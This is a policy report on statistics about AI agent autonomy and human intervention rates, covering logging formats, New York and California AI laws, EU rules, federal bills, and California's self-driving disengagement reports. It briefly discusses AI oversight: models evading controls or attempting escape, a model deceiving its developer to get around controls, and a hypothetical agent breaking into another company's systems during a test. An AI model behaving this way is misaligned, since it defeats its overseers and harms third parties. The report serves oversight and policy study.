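The format has no field for human approvals or interruptions, so a company could fill in every field and still be unable to calculate an intervention rate. Hou and colleagues designed it to help software teams cut costs and find out where tasks fail. Corrections that a programmer types to the agent should be fairly easy to record, because transcripts usually contain them, but approvals that a manager gives by email would be harder.

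Many companies already have monitoring software based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. According to Hou and colleagues, its conventions for generative AI include times, token counts and model names. By default, they do not connect sessions across agents, such as when a programmer uses both Claude Code and Cursor. Under a rule based on these conventions, businesses could report action volumes with little added work, but the rule would need extra fields for human oversight.

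The researchers tested their format for 93 days with four coding agents, covering 51 sessions and 6,775 requests. The gateway recorded only 91 of the requests. The other 6,684 bypassed it because they came from agents logged in through a subscription. A company that relied on gateway logs would therefore have missed 98.7% of the requests.

In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway's routing policy sent them to a MiniMax model, but the transcript recorded a Claude model. A company that used its transcripts to report usage by model would have credited the wrong developer.

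This was one small deployment, so 98.7% is not an estimate for companies in general. The researchers also have not measured how often their method matches the wrong records from the two sources. But subscription login is a common default for Claude Code and Codex, so other companies' gateways are likely to miss a good deal too. Hou and colleagues also warn that managers could misuse such records to rank or monitor programmers.

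### Computing run length and intervention rate

Suppose a recruitment agent produces the following log. The events are invented, but they include everything needed for both statistics.

| Time | Event | Approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Run starts | – | – |
| 09:01 | Agent reads 40 applications | Not needed | Completed |
| 09:03 | Agent ranks the applicants | Not needed | Completed |
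| 09:06 | Agent tries to send 30 rejections | Requested | Waiting |
| 09:16 | Recruiter says two applicants deserve an interview | Refused | Not sent |
| 09:18 | Agent tries to send 28 rejections | Requested | Waiting |
| 09:19 | Recruiter agrees | Approved | Sent |
| 09:20 | Run ends | – | – |

The run lasts 20 minutes from start to finish, but the agent spends 11 of them waiting for the recruiter:

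$$\text{working time} = 20 - (10 + 1) = 9 \text{ minutes}$$

If a new run begins each time the recruiter responds, the log contains three runs, with six, two and one minutes of work. The agent makes four tool calls (one to read, one to rank and two to send). The intervention rate per call is 25% if only refusals count as interventions and 50% if approvals count too.

If the log left out the recruiter's two responses and the approval column, it would show four tool calls over 20 minutes and no human involvement. The agent's apparent working time would more than double, and its measured intervention rate would fall to zero. Approval is therefore the most important field to add to existing formats, especially since a delay between two calls could be due to a slow tool just as easily as a person's review.

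To get quarterly figures, the business would repeat this for every run, take the median and upper percentiles of working time, and divide total interventions by total tool calls. It could then delete the individual records unless another law required it to keep them. The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft SAFE framework, from August 2026, concerns agent incidents, and people investigating those would need the individual records.

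### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act (S.8706-B/A.9581-B) in June 2026. According to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), the vote was 38 to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly. The act is mainly meant to measure AI's effect on jobs, but its questions for businesses also cover human oversight and how often and how long they use AI.

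The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business entity that does business in the state and either employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. It doesn't require those employees to work in New York, so on a literal reading a Texas company with 60 employees and a few New York customers might have to report. The first version applied only to businesses resident in the state and set the threshold at 100 employees (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S8706B*, 2026).

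By March 1 each year, a covered business would report to the state's Department of Labor on the previous calendar year. It would estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many it had led the business to hire and how many vacancies the business had left unfilled because of AI. The first two estimates also include employees whose hours changed. The business would then provide information on:

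- the objectives of its AI use
- any human oversight of AI
- the "frequency and length of use" of AI
- any use involving sensitive personal data, and how the business protects that data
- measures for oversight, risk reduction or other protections

The bill doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a business might wonder whether to include spam filters. It also doesn't define a unit of use. If a company has run an invoice agent since March 2024, and the agent now completes 300 four-minute runs a day, its "length of use" could be four minutes per run, 20 agent-hours per day or nearly three years. Its frequency could be "300 runs a day" or "daily".

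The oversight question has the same weakness. A business could answer "A manager supervises our AI systems" without saying whether the manager checks every payment or one in a thousand. Two businesses with identical logs could easily give different answers, so the bill as written would not produce comparable statistics on autonomy.

The Department of Labor could fix much of this. The bill requires it to design standard forms and allows it to add requirements about how AI affects hiring and business. The department could use the forms to collect the number of agent runs, their median length and the share in which a person refused or corrected an action. It is uncertain whether it would do this. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the things businesses would report, but not frequency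 or length of use. The sponsors and the unions supporting them mainly want data on jobs, which they hope will guide retraining and investment.

The department would publish its own report within 120 days of the deadline, or by June 29 in an ordinary year. The report would have to include aggregate data on employment effects, objectives and implementation, with an analysis by sector, location and size of business. Totals for frequency and length of use would be optional. The individual company reports would not automatically be public.

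The timing could also cause problems. The bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, with no transition period. If she signed it in December 2026, the first reports could be due on March 1, 2027 and cover 2026, a year in which few businesses would have known what to record. In later years, a company that kept logs for only the EU's six-month minimum would have nothing from before September when it wrote its March report, so it would have to compute monthly totals before deleting the logs.

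A business that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. This could seriously hurt a company with 51 employees but would hardly affect a large listed one. If a business corrects the violation within 90 days of receiving notice, the commissioner must waive or reduce the penalty. A company could therefore wait for a notice before filing and possibly pay nothing. The bill sets no separate penalty for a false report.

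### Employers' objections

The Business Council of New York State, which has more than 3,200 members, is the main employers' group against the bill. Its *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* argues that companies can't separate the effects of AI from ordinary restructuring and changes in the economy. This is a strong objection to the employment estimates. If a company adopts an agent, loses a major client and cuts ten jobs in the same quarter, nobody can say with much confidence how many of those jobs AI displaced.

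The Council quotes an earlier wording of the question, which covered the effects of "increased use" of AI. The version that passed refers only to "use", which arguably makes the question harder to answer, because "increased" at least implied a comparison with an earlier period.

The objection is much weaker for usage figures. A company can count how often its agents ran or how often staff refused an action without knowing why it cut jobs. If the state wanted to drop the most speculative part of the bill, it could keep the usage questions and make them more precise.

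Senator George Borrello made a similar point about causation when he voted against the bill. According to the Post-Journal, he called it "very onerous", objected to the daily fine and suggested that the Department of Labor survey employers instead. A survey would be cheaper and could reach a representative sample of businesses, but companies could decline to answer, which could skew the results. Requiring answers only from a random sample of smaller businesses would keep much of the saving.

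The Business Council also objects to the department's power to add reporting requirements, which it calls a "blank check". Its concern about unpredictable costs is reasonable, but the department could use the same power to correct the vague definitions that the Council complains about. Legislators could satisfy both sides by requiring the department to publish its definitions a year in advance and leave them unchanged for several years.

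Another objection is that reporting would discourage companies from adopting AI and expose their methods to competitors. The public report would contain aggregates, which reduces the risk of exposure, but the bill sets no minimum number of companies per category. If a rural county had only one large hospital, a table by sector and location could reveal that hospital's figures.

Finally, the Council argues that federal law will probably override the bill soon, so companies would pay to comply with a short-lived rule. Federal proposals only partly support this argument. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a law firm's survey of AI employment law, describes a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. That provision would probably not affect New York's bill, which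 concerns how employers use AI.

The White House's National Policy Framework, from March 2026, is a bigger threat. It recommends that Congress override state laws that unduly burden lawful activity assisted by AI, and a reporting duty might count as such a burden. The framework is not binding, however. It also calls for more federal tracking of how AI changes the workforce, so a federal law based on it could replace New York's data collection with a national version.

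### Whether the governor will sign

The bill was awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul in September 2026, when its status was last confirmed. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported on September 4 that lawmakers were urging her to act quickly. By November 23, she had acted on a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). As of December, it is unconfirmed whether the AI Labor Information Act was among them. If it was not, she should decide by the end of the year, which is the deadline for acting on bills sent to her, according to National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026).

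She could also sign the bill on condition that the legislature amends it. Clark reports that she made such agreements on at least five bills in the November batch. The amendments could define AI and a unit of use, and delay the first reports until businesses have had time to collect the data.

Hochul vetoed another AI disclosure bill in November, though it had passed almost unanimously. As WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) explains, the bill would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and raised possible free speech problems. She might also find the AI Labor Information Act inflexible, because it applies the same questions to every kind of AI. The free speech problem is less direct for this act, because businesses would report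 to a state department instead of displaying a warning to their users.

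## Whether frontier AI laws reach usage data

California and New York both have laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Neither requires developers to report any figures on how people use their agents. The EU's rules come closer, because a voluntary code calls for developers to describe how their models have been used. Officials in New York and Brussels could also use existing powers to demand statistics, though each power has limits.

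These laws apply to companies that train models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer under New York law if it only uses, hosts or builds on another developer's model. A travel company whose staff approve an agent's refunds would therefore be exempt, even though it, rather than the model's developer, can see the approvals.

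### What developers file in California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements are safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

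Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that spends billions on research but sells little could therefore avoid those duties even if it had thousands of agents working internally on its next model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved.

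"Intended uses" is the closest item to usage data. A developer could write "software development and business automation", and the entry would be accurate whether customers approved all of the agent's actions or none. The report is also due before or at release, when there is no public use to count. The next report is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Both states exempt these summaries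 from their public records laws.

In New York, a developer can propose a different schedule, but the office must agree to it. California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule if it notifies the state. Neither law lists what a summary must contain.

Developers don't have to report how much human oversight, intervention or supervision their models receive. This is surprising, because the laws define the danger partly by a lack of human oversight. Under RAISE, catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if enough people could be hurt or the damage could exceed $1 billion.

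### A filing without a usage number

The following summary is invented, but it would probably satisfy SB 53's duty to report on internal use:

> Between July and September, the company used its frontier models internally for software engineering, AI research and security testing. It assessed whether the models could evade its controls or carry out a major cyberattack, and concluded that the catastrophic risk from internal use remains low. Agents worked in restricted environments. An automated monitor checked their actions, and staff investigated the most serious cases. The company has since tightened access to one research system.

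A developer with 500 agents at work and staff who read one transcript in 50 could truthfully file this summary, and so could a developer with 30,000 agents and staff who read one transcript in a million.

A statistic gives a quantity, the thing counted and the period, for example "Staff read 600 of the 30 million agent transcripts from July to September", which is 0.002% of them. If agents produce 60 million transcripts in the next quarter and staff still read 600, the share halves to 0.001%. The sentence "staff investigated the most serious cases" could be true in both quarters, so it would not reveal the drop.

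The statistic is incomplete too, because it doesn't show whether staff read the right 600 transcripts, what the agents had access to or why the company considers the risk low. A regulator needs the narrative for that. But a company that already writes a quarterly risk summary could easily add a few figures, and officials could then check whether its description of the risk had kept up with the amount of agent activity.

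A developer can include such figures voluntarily, in the confidential summary or in a public system card (the document that describes a new model and its safety tests). California and New York both accept a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. RAISE forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

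If a developer cites a very low rate of escape attempts as evidence that its models are safe, but leaves out its least restricted agents, the claim could well be misleading under RAISE. The rule makes voluntary figures somewhat more trustworthy, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer a phrase like "remains low" over a percentage.

### Incident reports and the states' summaries

RAISE requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Developers use New York's form to provide the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the number of runs their agents completed in the same period.

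The definition is also narrow. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers during an internal test, copies customer records and causes $20 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. New York recognises four kinds of incident, and this one probably fits none of them:

- Theft of or tampering with model weights (the parameters that make up a model) counts only if it results in death or injury.
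- Harm from a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Deception counts if the model uses it against its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in that last sense. A regulator relying on these reports could therefore miss the kind of event that incident reporting is better suited to capture than routine statistics are.

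California is due to publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. Neither law requires a count of agent runs alongside the incident totals, so readers couldn't calculate the rate of incidents per run. New York's report may also include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could publish aggregate usage figures if it had them, as long as they didn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

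Illinois may add a third state law. Lawmakers there passed SB 315 in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest AI models. As of December, it is unconfirmed whether the bill is in force or requires any usage figures.

### New York's power to add reporting duties

Under RAISE, the office that administers the act may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. This clause could matter more for usage statistics than all the act's current reporting duties. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

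New York could use this clause to require, for example, a quarterly count of agent runs, the median and 99.9th percentile of run length, and the share of runs in which a person refused or corrected an action. It could also set definitions so that each developer doesn't choose its own unit.

The clause's list of examples is expressly not exhaustive, so it could cover figures on ordinary use, although a developer might object that the examples concern only incidents, safety protocols and frameworks. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to human oversight. Because the act is about catastrophic risk, the office would have a good argument for figures on agents that can attack computer systems or work on the developer's own models, but a weaker one for agents that plan holidays.

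Even a strict rule would cover only frontier developers, so it would miss approvals that only their customers can see. The office would also need staff who can choose good definitions. RAISE provides money for this by requiring large developers to pay the costs of administering the law.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, in addition to its logging rules for high-risk systems. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

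Two of those criteria are the number of registered end users and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. If the business-user threshold is met, the Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market. These figures have legal consequences, but they count customers instead of what agents do. Ten thousand firms that each send one request a week use a model less than a single firm whose agents send 20,000 a week.

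Annex XIII also lists a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Both appear under the model's capabilities, so the Commission could assess them from tests without knowing how much autonomy customers allow.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under Measure 7.1, a developer that has signed the safety chapter submits a report to the Commission's AI Office that describes, among other things, how its model has been used and is expected to be used, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models.

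Measure 7.1 comes closer to usage data than anything in SB 53 or RAISE, because it covers actual use as well as intended use. It also covers the internal research that people who study AI automation are concerned about. But it doesn't require any numbers. A developer could write "Staff have used the model extensively to write and review training code," which would describe past use without showing how often a person checked the code.

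These reports are better timed than the American transparency reports because signatories generally update them for their most capable models at least every six months. The first report precedes the model's release, so it can describe only internal use and early tests. The AI Office could build a series of comparable figures if it persuaded signatories to include the same few statistics in each update. The public might see little of these figures, since signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) similarly contrasts California's public transparency reports with the EU's requirement to disclose directly to regulators.

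Article 91 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. For example, if a developer reports that people closely supervise its internal agents, the Commission could ask what share of runs a person reviewed last quarter, because the answer would help it judge whether the developer manages the risk adequately. A provider that refuses or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

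This power, enforceable since August 2026, is probably the strongest route to usage figures in any of the laws in force. The Commission must tie each request to compliance, so it could investigate one company's doubtful claim but would find it harder to justify routine requests to every provider to publish industry statistics. The Act also requires the Commission to protect confidential business information.

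### Bills in Congress

Several transparency bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The AI Systems Transparency Act is the most recent general disclosure bill. Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford, two from each party, announced it on September 24 (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, the bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse and dangerous operation. Companies would have to update the disclosures when they released or substantially changed a model, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the requirement.

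A disclosure of what data a model collects could help someone who wants a usage statistic, though it is not one itself. A company that disclosed that it records every tool call and interruption would find it hard to claim later that it couldn't calculate an intervention rate. The bill also applies to open-source models, whose developers may have no such records to disclose.

An earlier House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC set disclosure rules. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* lists training data, a model's purposes and the computing power used to train it among the subjects the rules would cover. Like the Senate bill, it covers the model and its developer's handling of data, not how independently agents work.

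Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on June 25. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would also set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers, so it could include a break-in that RAISE leaves out. The bill has no reported requirement for routine figures.

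The FRONTIER Act is broader and has attracted more attention. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they decide whether to use a model internally. It also requires an outside auditor to check each year whether they follow the framework. It defines a large developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, so it would reach many companies that spend heavily but sell too little to meet the state thresholds.

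The bill's list of critical safety incidents would also cover more than New York's. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to model weights. The $20 million break-in would probably qualify if the developer had lost control of the agent, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

For the very largest developers, the bill adds assessments by licensed verification organisations, which would have to submit their planned metrics to the Commerce Department. An organisation could propose measuring how often people review or interrupt internal agents, but the choice would be left to each organisation, and two could choose different measures.

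The bill may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, was adding duties to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors. This would be the most direct opportunity in Congress to require autonomy statistics. Suitable statistics would include the share of research that agents lead and the share of agents' changes that people review, but a duty merely to "describe" progress would produce another narrative. The other lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and the full text was not public as of November 29.

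### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check usage figures, but reports of the accord mention no duty to compile or publish them. How far the companies have carried out the accord is unconfirmed as of December.

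The FTC inquiry could be more useful because the agency can compel companies to hand over records. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. The agency could ask for agent logs, compute the same statistics for each company and learn more than any current disclosure reveals. But the FTC normally keeps investigative material confidential, and the investigation will end, so it can't replace regularly published statistics. It is unconfirmed whether the agency has asked for usage data, or what it has found.

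### Whether federal law could override the states

No federal statute overrides SB 53 or RAISE. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the past year as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. The order, from December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme can implicitly override a state AI law that conflicts with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state AI laws.

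Federal pressure can affect state bills even without a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent in early 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader to oppose it. The letter may not have been the only cause, but a state that considers publishing agent statistics would have to expect similar opposition.

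The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be a firmer obstacle because it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress passed that text and New York later used RAISE to make developers report intervention rates, they could argue that the rule was a new obligation in risk transparency. The bill would leave state rules for deployers and users in place, so New York's proposed reporting duties for employers would be less open to this challenge.

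Trahan's revision would reverse this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her November 19 outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. There could be a dispute over whether a duty to publish statistics is "more protective." Such a duty gives the public more information but doesn't directly make any agent safer, and a developer might argue that a federal audit requirement protects people better. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating that states may require additional reports.

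Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for a federal law that leaves stronger state rules in place, though they will share power with a president who opposes many of those rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a debate on December 1, a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year, while a technology industry representative expected some federal movement. New York will therefore probably be free, for at least the first months of 2027, to decide whether its new office should ask for usage figures.

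### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Closest usage-related duty | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same; the state office may add reporting duties | Summaries confidential; added reports could be public |
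| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by lawmakers in May 2026; current status unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Answers to Commission requests for information | Confidential |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 7.1 | Voluntary | Description of how a model has been used | Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Announced September 2026; no later action confirmed | Disclosure of what data models collect | Apparently public |
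| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced March 2026; no later action confirmed | Disclosure of a model's purposes | Public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced June 2026; no later action confirmed | Incident reports within seven days | To the Commerce Department; most serious cases to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee; revision under way | Framework covering decisions on internal use; disclosures on recursive self-improvement planned | Framework public; planned disclosures unclear |
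| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls and an external auditor | No publication duty reported |
| FTC inquiry | Confirmed September 2026; outcome unconfirmed | Possible demands for company records | Normally confidential |

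## California's public reports on self-driving car interventions

None of the frontier AI laws requires companies to publish how often people step in while an agent is working, but California used to have a similar requirement for self-driving car companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced the requirement in 2014 and published the companies' reports every year. The DMV abolished the requirement in April 2026 because it no longer considered the figures a good measure of safety.

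### What companies had to report

California's self-driving car testing programme began in September 2014, according to *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021). Companies with a permit could test the cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat, and had to report each "disengagement", or switch from self-driving to human control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles began allowing tests without a driver in 2018.

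Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, switching off the self-driving mode counted as a disengagement only after a detected failure of the technology, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, it counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Under this wording, a company did not have to count a driver taking over just to park at the end of a shift.

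Companies filed reports by January 1 each year, normally covering the 12 months to November 30. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). They also listed how many miles each car drove itself each month. The DMV suspended at least one company's testing permit for failing to file (CollisionWeek, *Autonomous vehicle permit holders reported nearly 2 million test miles*, 2021).

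The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports left out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

This last exclusion mattered more as the technology matured. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) puts all companies' test miles for the 2023 reporting year at 9.1 million. The DMV counted 4.5 million for 2024, in *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and just over 9 million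 for 2025. Even if Waymo had driven every one of those test miles, the reports would have left out well over half of its driving, including the rides the public paid for.

### Miles per disengagement

The usual summary figure is test miles per disengagement. In the table, the 2018 figures come from Automotive Fleet, and the others come from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* and *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

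| Company | Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 1.26 million | About 110 | Over 11,000 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Waymo's figure nearly quadrupled in nine years, while Nuro's fell by two thirds in one year. Consumer Watchdog took the decline as evidence that Uber, Nuro's robotaxi partner, was rushing to deploy unproven technology. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi and may have been testing it on harder routes.

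Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Zoox reported only 20 disengagements, so given chance variation, its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is twice Waymo's figure, so chance doesn't explain the gap, but differences in routes or counting might. In 2018, Apple averaged 1.1 miles per disengagement, about one ten-thousandth of Waymo's figure that year. A gap that large probably reflects different counting as well as different technology. The California DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but it published them in a form that made such comparisons easy.

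### How the figure moves when safety doesn't

The self-driving truck company Starsky complained in HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point* that disengagement rates depend on the route. Its trucks might disengage several times one week on a new and difficult highway, then not at all the next week on an easy, familiar one.

Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. If it drives 80,000 freeway miles and 20,000 city miles in a year, it has 8 + 20 = 28 disengagements, or one every 3,571 miles. If the same car with the same software drives 20,000 freeway miles and 80,000 city miles the next year, it has 2 + 80 = 82 disengagements, or one every 1,220 miles.

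California's reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so analysts could count disengagements on freeways but couldn't calculate the rate per freeway mile. This was probably the easiest flaw to fix, since the companies knew where their cars had driven.

The purpose of a test also affects the number of interventions. A company looking for weaknesses will send its cars into roadworks and heavy rain, and so will tend to report more interventions than a company that repeats a familiar loop to get a low count. Publishing the counts rewards easy testing, much as New York's report cards rewarded surgeons for avoiding the sickest patients.

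Deciding which takeovers count is harder to standardise. If a test driver grabs the wheel because a cyclist wobbles, the car might have braked by itself half a second later. If drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, a company that reports every takeover has a figure of 1,000 miles per reported takeover. A company that reports only the 20 it decides were needed for safety has a figure of 5,000. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes how Nvidia records the reasons for disengagements. Staff must complete a survey after each one before the car can drive itself again. This makes the records prompt and complete, but the reasons still depend partly on staff's opinions.

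The California DMV was inconsistent about what its old rule covered. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says that the rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, but the rule's text was much narrower. The dozens of companies reading the rule probably interpreted it differently too.

The figure also depends on how cautious the drivers are. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* summarises research on the reports from 2014 to 2019. Drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Disengagements by the system became rarer with experience, but manual ones rose slightly. The researchers thought drivers might have lost confidence in the technology or learned its limits. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt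 more often is similarly ambiguous.

### What researchers learned from the reports

The reports were still one of the few public sources on how the technology performed on real roads. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) used them to study the causes and effects of failures in 144 vehicles. Between 2014 and 2017, these vehicles drove 1,116,605 miles and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, or about one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident every 26,600 miles.

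There were about 127 disengagements for every accident, so researchers could study failures long before there were enough accidents to analyse. Consumer Watchdog cites a RAND report which found that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Disengagements can provide earlier evidence about safety only if they are related to accidents, and a count that includes many precautionary takeovers may be only loosely related to them.

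In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader analysed how far cars drove before a failure and what triggered disengagements. They focused on disengagements because handing control to a driver who isn't ready can be dangerous. They described the data from 2014 to 2017 as fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the regulations.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched the annual disengagement reports to companies' separate crash reports and found that some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the annual ones. Researchers could discover these omissions only because California required two kinds of report about the same events. The paper also found that the disengagement reports had no uniform format until 2017, and that companies still used their own terms for causes after that.

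The written descriptions were useful despite their inconsistent terms. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used language-processing software to sort the 2023 descriptions into groups, then assigned a cause to each group by hand. The U.S. Department of Transportation also analysed the reports in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), as the first part of an effort to define the crash problem for automated vehicles.

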